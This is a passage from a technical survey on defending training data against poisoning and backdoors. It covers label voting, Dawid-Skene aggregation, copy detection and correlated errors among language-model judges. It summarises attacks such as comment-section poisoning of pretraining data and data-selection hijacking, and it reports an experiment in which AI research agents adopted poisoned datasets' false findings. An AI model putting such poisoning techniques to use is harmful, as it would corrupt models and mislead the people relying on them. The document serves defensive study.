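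If some of the vendor's images also have labels from other sources, a defender can use those images to estimate the vendor's reliability and assume that the vendor is equally accurate on the rest. But each sample selected for the base set still needs several votes. When two answers are equally common, one vote from a source with a reliability of 0.95 leaves a 5% chance of error, which is about a hundred times too high even for a set of 100 samples.

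A defender could get those votes by having several annotators label the same samples, by finding the same record on several websites, or by training a model on one source and using it to label another source's samples.

### Several annotators label one sample

When there are several annotators, each sample is an item and each annotator's label for it is a vote. The sample's original label is another vote, so the method also estimates how reliable the original source is. A base set can be small, so the defender has to pay for extra labels on only a few thousand candidates.

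Models can do some of this work. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that handles both images and text to check whether each label fits its picture. For an image labeled "airplane", one question might be whether the object is designed to fly. On CIFAR-10, the model answered six questions per image, and the method removed an image if fewer than half of the answers fitted the label. In tests of six backdoor attacks, with 9% of the images poisoned, the method caught 99.91% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean ones.

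These figures come close to what a base set needs. About 4 of the 4,500 poisoned images would remain among some 44,000 clean ones, an error rate of roughly 9 in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 remaining images would have about a 91% chance of being entirely clean. However, all six answers come from the same model, so they are not independent votes. All the attacks also changed the poisoned images' labels. SIG was originally a clean-label attack, but Zhu and colleagues relabeled its images too.

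### The same record on several websites

For web data, the item can be a record that several sites carry, such as a picture, and the vote can be each site's description of it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) suggest a rule of this kind in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* for collections like Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages with no trusted original for comparison. Under their rule, a developer would trust an image-caption pair only if it appeared on many different websites.

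Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites, and they compare the difficulty to that of reaching consensus in a blockchain. The rule would also have to fit how a particular training process converts web content into data and resolves conflicting versions. They therefore leave the details to future work and do not test the idea.

The rule currently counts only votes in favor. A site may lack a picture-caption pair because its owners never saw it, so a missing pair is not a vote against. To estimate reliability, the defender needs sites that can contradict each other, for example by giving the same picture different captions. Pictures that appear on only one site get no second vote, so the selected set would probably lean towards widely copied material such as news and product photographs.

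One party may also write text that appears on many sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. In their simulations, some text inserted into these sections passed through the usual extraction and filtering into the training data. Someone who posts the same claim on ten sites therefore creates ten apparent votes without owning any of the sites.

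### A model trained on one source labels another's samples

The defender can still check sources against each other when they share no samples, as long as they cover the same classes. The defender trains a model on each source and uses it to label the other sources' samples. Each item is again a sample, and the votes on it are its original label and the predictions of the models trained on the other sources.

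Brodley and Friedl, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, use this procedure to find ordinary label errors. They divide a dataset into parts, train several learning algorithms on all parts but one, and have the resulting classifiers label the part left out. Their majority filter removes a sample if more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, and their consensus filter removes it only if all of them do. Filtering improved the final model's accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. A base set needs a stricter rule than either, which keeps a sample only if every classifier reproduces its label.

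Such a rule would also discard unusual samples with correct labels, because Brodley and Friedl's classifiers have trouble distinguishing exceptions from errors. If one mechanism labeled all the data, its systematic errors are in every part of the data, so the classifiers learn these errors and agree with the wrong labels.

Brodley and Friedl divide the data without regard to its origin, but a defender facing an attacker should divide it by source. Suppose one source adds a trigger to pictures of cats and labels them "dog". If these pictures are spread over all the parts, every classifier learns the trigger and reproduces the wrong label. A model trained only on other sources has never seen the trigger and will usually answer "cat". *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a learner can cope with several datasets when an attacker has corrupted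 some of them, but only if it takes into account which dataset each sample came from.

In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues divided the data by time instead. They wanted to clean the training data for intrusion detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like. They cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours, trained a small model on each slice, and had every model judge every packet as normal or abnormal. They kept a packet if the share of "abnormal" votes was no higher than a threshold V. This raised the detectors' average detection rate about fivefold.

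Models contaminated by an attack classify its packets as normal. If a share p of the models is contaminated and all the others classify the packets as abnormal, the method removes the packets whenever 1 − p is greater than V. With V set at 5%, it would remove an attack that had contaminated 90% of the slices, though it would also discard much harmless but unusual traffic. Cretu and colleagues assume that each attack affects only a minority of slices. For attacks that persist through most of the data, they propose that different organizations exchange their models of abnormal traffic.

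### Correct labels on altered pictures

Votes about labels cannot reveal clean-label poison, in which the example is altered but its label is correct. If a source supplies an altered picture of a dog with the label "dog", annotators and other websites will also call it a dog. So will a model trained on another source, unless the alteration happens to confuse it.

The Dawid-Skene model would rightly give this label a probability close to 1. More accurate label votes would not remove the poison and could slightly increase its share of the data. If 20% of the images have wrong labels and another 1% are clean-label poison, a perfect label check removes the 20% and leaves the poison, raising its share from 1% to 1.25%.

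Researchers who build label checks accept this limit. Zhu and colleagues call their method inappropriate for clean-label attacks. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes checks based on inconsistent labels as less effective against these attacks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label checks for attacks that change labels, but other tools for clean-label attacks, such as examining a model's internal representations of the samples.

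### Votes about integrity

To detect clean-label poison, the sources would have to vote on whether someone has tampered with a sample, rather than on its class label. Han and colleagues call these votes integrity judgments and expect them to come from forensic work or from inspection by experts or crowd workers.

Several annotators could judge the integrity of the same pictures, but people rarely notice clean-label poison, so their votes would contain very little information. Suppose 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and annotators flag 14% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. The formula for votes coded as 1 and 0 then gives a covariance of about 0.00008 between two annotators' votes. Even with 50,000 pictures, the sampling error of that covariance is about 0.0004, five times as large, so the defender could not tell these annotators from guessers.

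Votes on a sample's quality are a poor substitute. Developers who fine-tune language models often use an automated selector to pick the most valuable records from a large pool. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* that a supplier can adapt harmful records to what a selector prefers. In one test, harmful records' share of the selection was 6.67 times their share of the pool.

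Their defence flags suppliers whose records the selector chooses suspiciously often, then keeps only records that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. This eliminated the poisoned records in a test with insecure code, but in a test with false facts, the share of poisoned records was still 0.67 times as high in the selection as in the pool. At that ratio, if 9% of the pool were poisoned, about 6% of the selection would be, which is far too much for a base set.

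**Identical copies.** Parties can also vote on integrity more directly, using the file itself. The item is a web address, and each party's vote is the file it downloaded from that address. The parties can compare the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change when any part of a file changes.

Carlini and colleagues made such a comparison for Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the copies downloaded in 2018. Most of the 1.8 million changes were probably harmless, because sites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Exact matching would discard all the changed images, 62% of those available, but a base set can do without them. A perceptual hash, which ignores small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can alter a picture to fool it.

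A match shows that the file did not change between the two downloads. The test would detect that someone had bought an expired domain and replaced a picture, but not that the picture was already poisoned in 2018. The table compares this test with votes on labels for three samples that an attacker might supply.

| Sample | Annotators' labels | Model trained on another source | Copy downloaded earlier |
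|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat picture labeled "dog" | Disagree | Disagrees | Matches |
| Cat picture with a trigger, labeled "dog" | Disagree | Disagrees | Differs if the attacker added the trigger after the first download |
| Slightly altered dog picture labeled "dog" | Agree | Usually agrees | Differs if the attacker altered it after the first download |

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose that dataset creators sign their datasets' hashes. Anyone could then check a copy without finding a second one, but would have to trust the creator. Stokes et al. describe training data at the time as widely replicated but weakly authenticated, rarely with more than a simple hash on a website.

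**Statistics across datasets.** If sources have no files in common, a defender can still compare their statistics. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) measures the distance between each source's data and a small trusted dataset. The distance is the largest difference in any predictor's error rate between the two. More distant sources get less weight in training. The defender here has no trusted dataset, but could instead compute the distance between every pair of sources and prefer those that resemble many others.

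Such a comparison is too coarse to detect a small amount of poison. Poisoning a share p of a source's samples changes any predictor's error rate on that source by at most p. Ten poisoned samples in 1,000 therefore change it by at most one percentage point, which is about the sampling error of a 10% error rate measured on 1,000 samples. Honest sources that photograph dogs in different settings may differ by much more.

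*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) looks for inconsistency within a dataset instead. It divides the data into subsets so that training a model on one does not improve its performance on the others. In its tests, the poisoned samples separated from the clean ones because learning the attacker's pattern did not help the model recognize ordinary pictures, or vice versa. Removing the poisoned samples lowered the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Subsets in effect agree here when they teach the same task, which can be tested without anyone judging the labels.

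### An experiment with research agents

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) provide the most direct evidence that comparing datasets can expose tampering. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, they tested whether AI agents doing research would notice a poisoned dataset. For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they altered an existing dataset to support a false conclusion and placed it, with misleading documentation, on a data-sharing platform such as GitHub or Kaggle. The copies were private but appeared public to the agents.

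Each dataset had one version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it. Three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, researched every topic with three prompts. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of runs they fully adopted its false findings, without detecting the poison or mentioning any caveats. They flagged a problem in only 6% of runs.

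Some agents retrieved both the genuine dataset and the altered one, but questioned the genuine dataset's methods and accepted the altered one. A conflict between two datasets shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

Another 450 runs tested two remedies, with 150 runs for each of three conditions. One group of agents received a short prompt with no remedy, and another received instructions to act as a rigorous and critical scientist. The last group received the same instructions plus an audit with five checks:

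- whether credible papers cite the dataset
- whether downloads, stars or similar signs suggest that people use it
- whether its values contain statistical anomalies
- whether it is consistent with other datasets on the topic
- whether someone may have manipulated it to distort the results

With the scientist instructions alone, 16.67% of runs still ended in a fully poisoned conclusion. With the audit, none of the 150 runs did, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. In a further 8.67% of audited runs, some poisoned results reached the report alongside a caveat or a partial detection. The agents flagged the dataset in 77.33% of audited runs, including cases where they suspected an honest mistake. In three cases (2%), the audit resulted in advice against using a genuine dataset.

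Different agents tended to miss the poison in different runs. Gyevnár and colleagues also counted a dataset as flagged if at least one of the three agents flagged it, which raised detection in the audited runs by 18.67 percentage points, to 96%. If the agents had missed the poison independently, each at the average rate, detection would have been about 98.8%. So, at least for this task, their errors were fairly close to the conditional independence that the Dawid-Skene model assumes.

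Gyevnár and colleagues also examined which checks best predicted that an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk. Inconsistency with other datasets was the strongest predictor, and a worse score on this check multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648. The odds ratio was 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for the check on papers, and 30 for the check on signs of use. But the agents gave both the scores and the final rating, so these ratios reflect which evidence the agents relied on, not how accurately each check identifies poisoned data.

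The experiment supports comparing datasets, since agents that looked for other data on the same topic often recognized the altered version without a trusted original. It does not show how much of the improvement came from that comparison, because the five checks always ran together, on top of the scientist instructions.

Selecting training samples also differs from the agents' task, which was to accept or reject a whole table of data. The poison in the table was strong enough to change a conclusion, and therefore to alter the statistics that the audit examined. Poison in a training set can be effective without altering such statistics. For example, comparing averages across datasets would not reveal the two images in 20,000 that undid most of Wang and colleagues' repair of CLIP.

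## How precise is agreement when sources err independently?

Suppose several sources vote on each sample's label, they err independently, and the defender knows how reliable each one is. In this best case for the Dawid-Skene method, the defender can calculate exactly how often an agreed label is wrong. A clean sample here means one with the correct label, since votes on labels cannot reveal clean-label poison.

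### Votes as weights

As before, source i answers a yes/no question correctly with probability pᵢ, its vote xᵢ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and π is the share of true "yes" items. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and each "no" vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,  with wᵢ = log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)].

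This is the E-step in another form. A source with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.8 has 1.39, and one with 0.6 has only 0.41, so one 0.9 source outweighs five 0.6 sources. A source that guesses at random has a weight of zero. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no rule makes fewer mistakes than following the sign of this sum, if both answers are equally common.

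For a base set, the size of the sum matters as well as its sign. If the evidence favors an answer by a total of T, that answer is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + eᵀ). A defender can set a minimum T and discard every item below it. For a 95% chance that a set of 1,000 samples is entirely clean, the minimum must be about 9.9. The table shows how many agreeing votes are needed to reach that minimum when all sources are equally reliable and both answers are equally common.

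| Reliability of each source | Weight of one vote | Agreeing votes needed | Items on which that many sources all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 4 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 12 | 1.4% |

The strength of a vote depends only on how far one answer leads the other, so the sources need not be unanimous. For sources with a reliability of 0.8, a vote of 14 to 6 is as strong as a vote of 8 to 0. With 20 such sources, the correct answer leads by at least 8 votes on 91% of items, whereas eight sources all agree on only 17%. Enough weak sources can therefore select very clean data while keeping most of the items.

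### Trading yield for precision

The next table gives the results for three, four and five sources with a reliability of 0.9, again with both answers equally common. The share of items kept is almost the same as the yield.

| Rule | Items kept | Chance that a kept label is wrong | Chance that 1,000 kept labels are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources, unanimous | 73% | 1 in 730 | 25% |
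| Four sources, unanimous | 66% | 1 in 6,562 | 86% |
| Five sources, unanimous | 59% | 1 in 59,050 | 98% |
| Five sources, at most one dissenting | 92% | 1 in 1,998 | 61% |
| Five sources, majority vote | 100% | 1 in 117 | 0.02% |

Each additional agreeing source cuts the error by a factor of about nine but reduces the yield by only a tenth. Accepting one dissenting vote among five raises the error about thirtyfold. Out of 50,000 samples, five sources would agree on about 29,500, so a defender who needs 1,000 can require unanimity and still have plenty. In principle, five fairly good annotators are enough to meet the target.

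General theorems are less useful here than direct counting. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the weighted vote's error over all items is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over the sources. For the five sources in the table, this bound is 11%, while the actual error is 0.86%.

Unanimous labels can be more reliable when there are more classes. With ten classes, if each source spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones, three sources rarely make the same mistake. A unanimous label is then wrong once in 59,050, the same as with five sources and two classes. But *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes an even spread of errors as typically unrealistic. If sources that misjudge a cat always call it a dog, three agreeing votes are again wrong once in 730.

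### When the reliability estimate is wrong

These figures depend heavily on the reliabilities. Suppose the defender believes that the five sources each have a reliability of 0.9, but it is really 0.8. About one in 1,025 unanimous labels is then wrong, and the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct falls from 98% to 38%. The defender could notice an error this large, because the sources would agree unanimously on 33% of items instead of the expected 59%. With a smaller error, such as a true reliability of 0.88, five sources still meet the 95% target.

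Such a gap could arise if the defender measures reliability under one set of conditions and relies on it under another. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that changing the prompt's wording or the model can shift language models' annotations by 12 to 85 percentage points. A reliability estimated with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

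Too little data is a second cause. If a defender could check n votes from a source of reliability p against an answer key, the standard error of the source's weight would be about 1 / √(np(1 − p)). With five sources, each of reliability 0.9 and with 50 checked votes, the predicted chance that a unanimous label is wrong would typically be off by a factor of nearly 3 in either direction. With 200 checked votes each, the factor would be 1.7. Without a key and with only a few sources, the estimates are worse.

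A source may also make no mistakes in a small sample, which would give it an infinite weight. For example, a source with a reliability of 0.9 has a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 answers right. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using the estimated reliability minus one half as a safer weight. This weight works with as few as one marked answer per source, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

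Proven guarantees require far more data than these rules of thumb. For 95% confidence that all five weights are within 0.5 of their true values, Berend and Kontorovich's condition requires about 5,400 marked answers per source, while the usual normal approximation gives about 300. Gao and Zhou's guarantee requires no answer key, but it does require many sources. With 30,000 items, it ensures that no source's estimated reliability is off by more than 0.037. If the estimates for five sources were all too high by that amount, a unanimous label would be wrong about once in 9,900 times, rather than once in 59,050 as the estimates imply.

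### Sparse votes

Most sources vote on only some of the items. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 workers, each between 30% and 90% accurate, and 1,000 yes/no tasks. When every worker voted on every task, their method got 0.01% of the answers wrong. The error rose to 0.84% when each worker voted on half the tasks, and to 7.64% when each voted on a fifth.

Poor reliability estimates account for little of this increase. In the last case, each worker voted on about 200 tasks, which was enough to judge them fairly well. Each task had about 20 votes, and with that many votes of this quality, even someone who knew the workers' exact error rates would get roughly 7% of the answers wrong. For a base set, having few votes per item mainly reduces the yield, because fewer items have enough evidence to pass the threshold.

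Estimates of a source's accuracy are less precise when the source has labeled only a few items, or only a few of a particular class. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error in a source's estimated accuracy on a class can shrink no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of items of that class the source has labeled. If a source labels 2% of 50,000 items, only about ten of those will come from a class that makes up 1% of the data.

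In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) studied a sparse case with real annotators. They added annotators of CIFAR-10 images, starting with the least accurate, until each of 10,000 images had at least one label, which took 511 annotators. Many of the wrong majority labels came from a single vote. CROWDLAB combines the annotators' votes with an image classifier's predictions, weighting each by its estimated trustworthiness. The 100 labels it rated least reliable were wrong about 18 times as often as randomly chosen labels, compared with 13 times for the Dawid-Skene method. This result favors using the classifier, but it covers the labels rated least reliable, while a base set would use those rated most reliable.

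### Items of unequal difficulty

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a source is equally likely to err on every item with the same true answer. If some items are harder than others, sources tend to err on the same items, even if none of them influences another. The next table shows the effect for five sources, each with an average reliability of 0.9. Its third column gives the error a defender would predict after estimating reliability from pairwise agreement rates.

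| Accuracy of each source | Items with unanimous votes | Predicted error | True error | Chance that 1,000 are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every item | 59% | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 59,050 | 98% |
| 0.99 on half the items, 0.81 on the rest | 65% | 1 in 106,000 | 1 in 5,250 | 83% |
| 0.975 on 80% of items, 0.6 on the rest | 72% | 1 in 335,000 | 1 in 353 | 6% |

In the last row, the true error is about 950 times the predicted one. The sources agree more often than they would if all items were equally hard, so the defender estimates their reliability at 0.927 instead of 0.9. The test with four sources, which compares products of agreement rates, would not reveal the problem because every pair agrees equally often. The share of unanimous votes would reveal it, since it is 72% and the model predicts 69%, but detecting a gap that small takes a few thousand items.

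Adding sources would still solve the problem, but more slowly than the model predicts. With ten sources, the error in the last row would fall to about 1 in 30,000, while the simple calculation for a reliability of 0.9 gives 1 in 3.5 billion.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD that includes difficulty. Source i answers item j correctly with probability

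1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ)),

where αᵢ is the source's ability and βⱼ, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. A source with an ability of 2 is correct 98% of the time when β is 2, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. *OpinionRank* (2021) gives results for a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 items, half of them hard. Majority vote got 11.2% of the labels wrong and GLAD 4.5%.

GLAD is less helpful for choosing among unanimous items. It estimates an item's difficulty mainly from how much the sources disagree on it, so a hard item that all five sources get wrong looks like an easy one. GLAD could make the defender more cautious about unanimous items in general, but it could not pick out the wrong ones. Its formula also never gives an able source less than a 50% chance of being right, so it cannot represent an item that most good annotators get wrong.

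### Quality on a continuous scale

The Dawid-Skene model sorts items into fixed classes, which suits a label such as "cat" better than a rating of how well a caption fits its picture. For such ratings, some error remains however many items are judged. *AGORA* measures this error as the drop in squared correlation between estimated and true quality, relative to the best possible estimate. With simulated ratings on a five-point scale, the drop was between 0.002 and 0.004 for five judges and between 0.050 and 0.055 for forty. It probably grows with more judges because their combined ratings contain finer distinctions than five classes can express.

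These numbers don't measure how often labels are wrong, and the effect is slight for small panels. In tests with five language-model judges and all available items, *AGORA*'s method beat Dawid-Skene by only 0.001 to 0.012 in rank correlation with human ratings. The advantage was about 0.03 with 50 items, where the Dawid-Skene model has too little data for its many parameters. *AGORA* proves that the two approaches are equally efficient when true quality has only two levels.

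The error floor is therefore not a serious problem for ordinary yes/no labels. It matters more when the answer depends on a cutoff, such as whether a caption is good enough to keep. Captions near the cutoff are then the hard items, and the judges' errors will coincide on them.

### Agreed items are easy and common

Selecting by agreement also changes the mix of items in the base set. In the last row of the difficulty table, hard items make up 20% of the data but only 2.4% of the unanimous items. A defence that learns what clean data look like from such a set might wrongly flag unusual but clean samples as poison. With web data, the selection would also favour widely copied items, on which the sources may be more reliable than on the rest of their data.

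Agreement is less precise for rare classes. Suppose that 1% of samples belong to a rare class and that five sources each have a reliability of 0.9 on both classes. The low prior subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of the rare class, which cancels about two votes. A unanimous label for the rare class is therefore wrong once in 597 times, compared with once in 59,050 if the two classes were equally common.

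A random selection of 1,000 unanimous samples would still have a 98% chance of being entirely clean, but only about ten of them would belong to the rare class. If the defender took 500 samples from each class, the chance would fall to 43%. Requiring seven agreeing sources would reduce the error rate for the rare class to about 1 in 48,000, but only about 478 of the rare class's 1,000 samples would pass, slightly fewer than the 500 needed for the balanced set.

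The problem is worse if the sources are also less accurate on the rare class. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority vote can have high overall accuracy while missing rare classes. It also derives what share of the sources must be specialists in a class for majority vote to recover that class as the number of sources grows. If the specialists are right 90% of the time on the class and the other sources are almost always wrong, more than 56% of the sources must be specialists.

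Singer and colleagues combine Dawid-Skene's class-dependent accuracy with GLAD's item difficulty, giving each source a separate ability and each item a separate difficulty for every class. On 33 crowdsourced datasets, their model consistently found the largest share of rare-class items. That would raise the yield for rare classes, but a base set also needs high precision. A model can find more rare items by assigning the rare label more often, which can lower precision.

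## What happens when sources copy or share errors?

Suppose that five sources, each with a reliability of 0.9, err independently on almost every item, but all give the same wrong answer on 1 item in 1,000. They may have consulted the same faulty reference, or the picture may show a wolf that everyone takes for a husky. Nobody intends to deceive. If c is the share of items with a common error and p is each source's reliability on the rest, a unanimous yes/no label is wrong with probability

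[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)⁵] / [c + (1 − c)(p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵)] = 0.00101 / 0.5909 = 0.0017.

That is 1.7 wrong labels in 1,000, about a hundred times the rate for fully independent sources. The chance that 1,000 unanimous labels are all correct falls from 98% to 18%.

### A floor that more sources cannot lower

Adding sources makes the unanimous labels worse. With ten sources, 2.9 in 1,000 are wrong, and with twenty, 8.2 in 1,000 are. Shared errors are always unanimous, while more and more of the correct items are excluded because at least one source gets them wrong. A rule that tolerates some dissent avoids this problem, but its error rate still cannot drop below 1 in 1,000, however many sources vote. Five unanimous sources could meet the 95% target for a set of 1,000 only if they shared a wrong answer on no more than about 1 item in 50,000, which is equivalent to one image in the whole CIFAR-10 training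 set.

The defender would be very unlikely to notice the shared errors from the votes. These errors raise the share of unanimous items by only about 4 in 100,000 over what the Dawid-Skene model predicts from the pairwise agreement rates. The defender would need on the order of 100 million items to tell that difference from chance.

Hard items, on which all sources are less accurate, do not create this kind of error floor as long as each source is still right more often than not. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that majority voting has a floor exactly when some shared circumstances make the whole group less accurate than chance. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models shared mistakes as driven by one hidden factor, and also finds an error that large committees cannot remove. Once calibrated on the votes of 28 language models, that model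 predicted the losses from voting on new items.

### Nine judges and about two votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Code each source's vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let φ be the average correlation between two sources' errors. The average of m such votes then varies as much as the average of

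m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

independent votes. As m grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this number for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used their majority answer as the gold label.

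| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, out of 9 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected figure would be 99.99%. A base set of 1,000 labels chosen by unanimity would contain about 90 errors. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than the rest, since accuracy was only 63.1% on the items with any disagreement.

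The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than majority vote on MNLI. A judge that makes the common mistakes agrees with the others more often, so the method can overestimate its reliability. Better estimates would hardly have helped. When Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy against the gold labels, the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, to 72.2%. More judges would not have helped much either, because five of the nine already supplied 1.96 effective votes on average. Leaving out any one of six judges raised the accuracy.

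Varying the prompts or suppliers did not restore independence either. Changing the wording, label order or output randomness left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60.

Some of these "errors" may be legitimate disagreement, because the gold label is the majority choice of human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of those items, no answer had the support of half the annotators, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they amounted to 5.8 effective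 votes. The draws for any one item are independent, so the correlation between them across items comes only from ambiguity. It was about 0.08, a fifth of the correlation between the models. Even among the third of items on which people agreed most, all nine models were wrong on 5 of 334.

Kohli also used RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed. Majority vote reached 92.7% accuracy, with only 1.99 effective votes. All nine models favored the first response, which may have contributed to the correlation.

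A low effective number of votes is a useful warning, but a high one does not make unanimous labels safe. In the opening example, the correlation between two sources' errors is only 0.009, so the five sources are equivalent to 4.8 independent votes. But their unanimous labels are wrong a hundred times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

### The same wrong answers elsewhere

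Other tests also show language models sharing errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also finds signs of shared, confident errors across providers, but its comparison covers only 46 questions.

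The correlation does depend on the task. When Gyevnár and colleagues' three research agents looked for tampered datasets, they missed them almost independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of correlation from that of accuracy. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

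e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 3.7% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing that two models come from different families does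 little to help a defender predict how often they will err together.

A defender without gold labels can detect some shared errors by asking models about opposites. A model might judge "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared error. The count misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which look exactly like correct verdicts, so a count of zero wouldn't show that two models share no errors. With the tendency to say yes removed, the count found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers.

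### How to recognise copying

Websites often share errors simply because one has copied from another. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare detecting this to how teachers check a multiple-choice exam for cheating. Two good students will have many right answers in common without cheating, but two students with the same unusual wrong answers have probably copied.

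Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turn this into a calculation. Suppose each item has one true value and n false ones, and that independent sources spread their errors evenly over the false values. A copier takes each value from the other source with probability c and otherwise finds its own, with reliability p. Dividing the probability of each outcome under copying by its probability under independence gives three ratios:

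| What the two sources give | Copying relative to independence |
|---|---|
| The same false value | 1 − c + cn / (1 − p) |
| The same true value | 1 − c + c / p |
| Different values | 1 − c |

Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds of copying as the prior odds multiplied by the ratios for all items the sources have in common. Equivalently, one can add the logarithms of the prior odds and the ratios to get the log posterior odds.

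*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ten sources list the capitals of five American states, with c = 0.8 and n = 50. Two sources with a reliability of 0.2 both give Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey. The likelihood ratio of copying to independence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 50 / 0.8, or about 50, and its logarithm is 3.9. If two sources with a reliability of 0.99 both give the true capital, the ratio is 1.008 and its logarithm is only 0.01. The first pair shares three false values and one true one and differs once, so its logarithms add up to 11.58. This lowers the chance that the two sources are independent from 80% to 0.004%. For two accurate sources that share four true values, the chance falls only to 79%.

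Once copying is likely, the method discounts the copier's votes. If a source is known to copy 80% of its values and it agrees with the original source, its vote counts a fifth as much as an independent source's.

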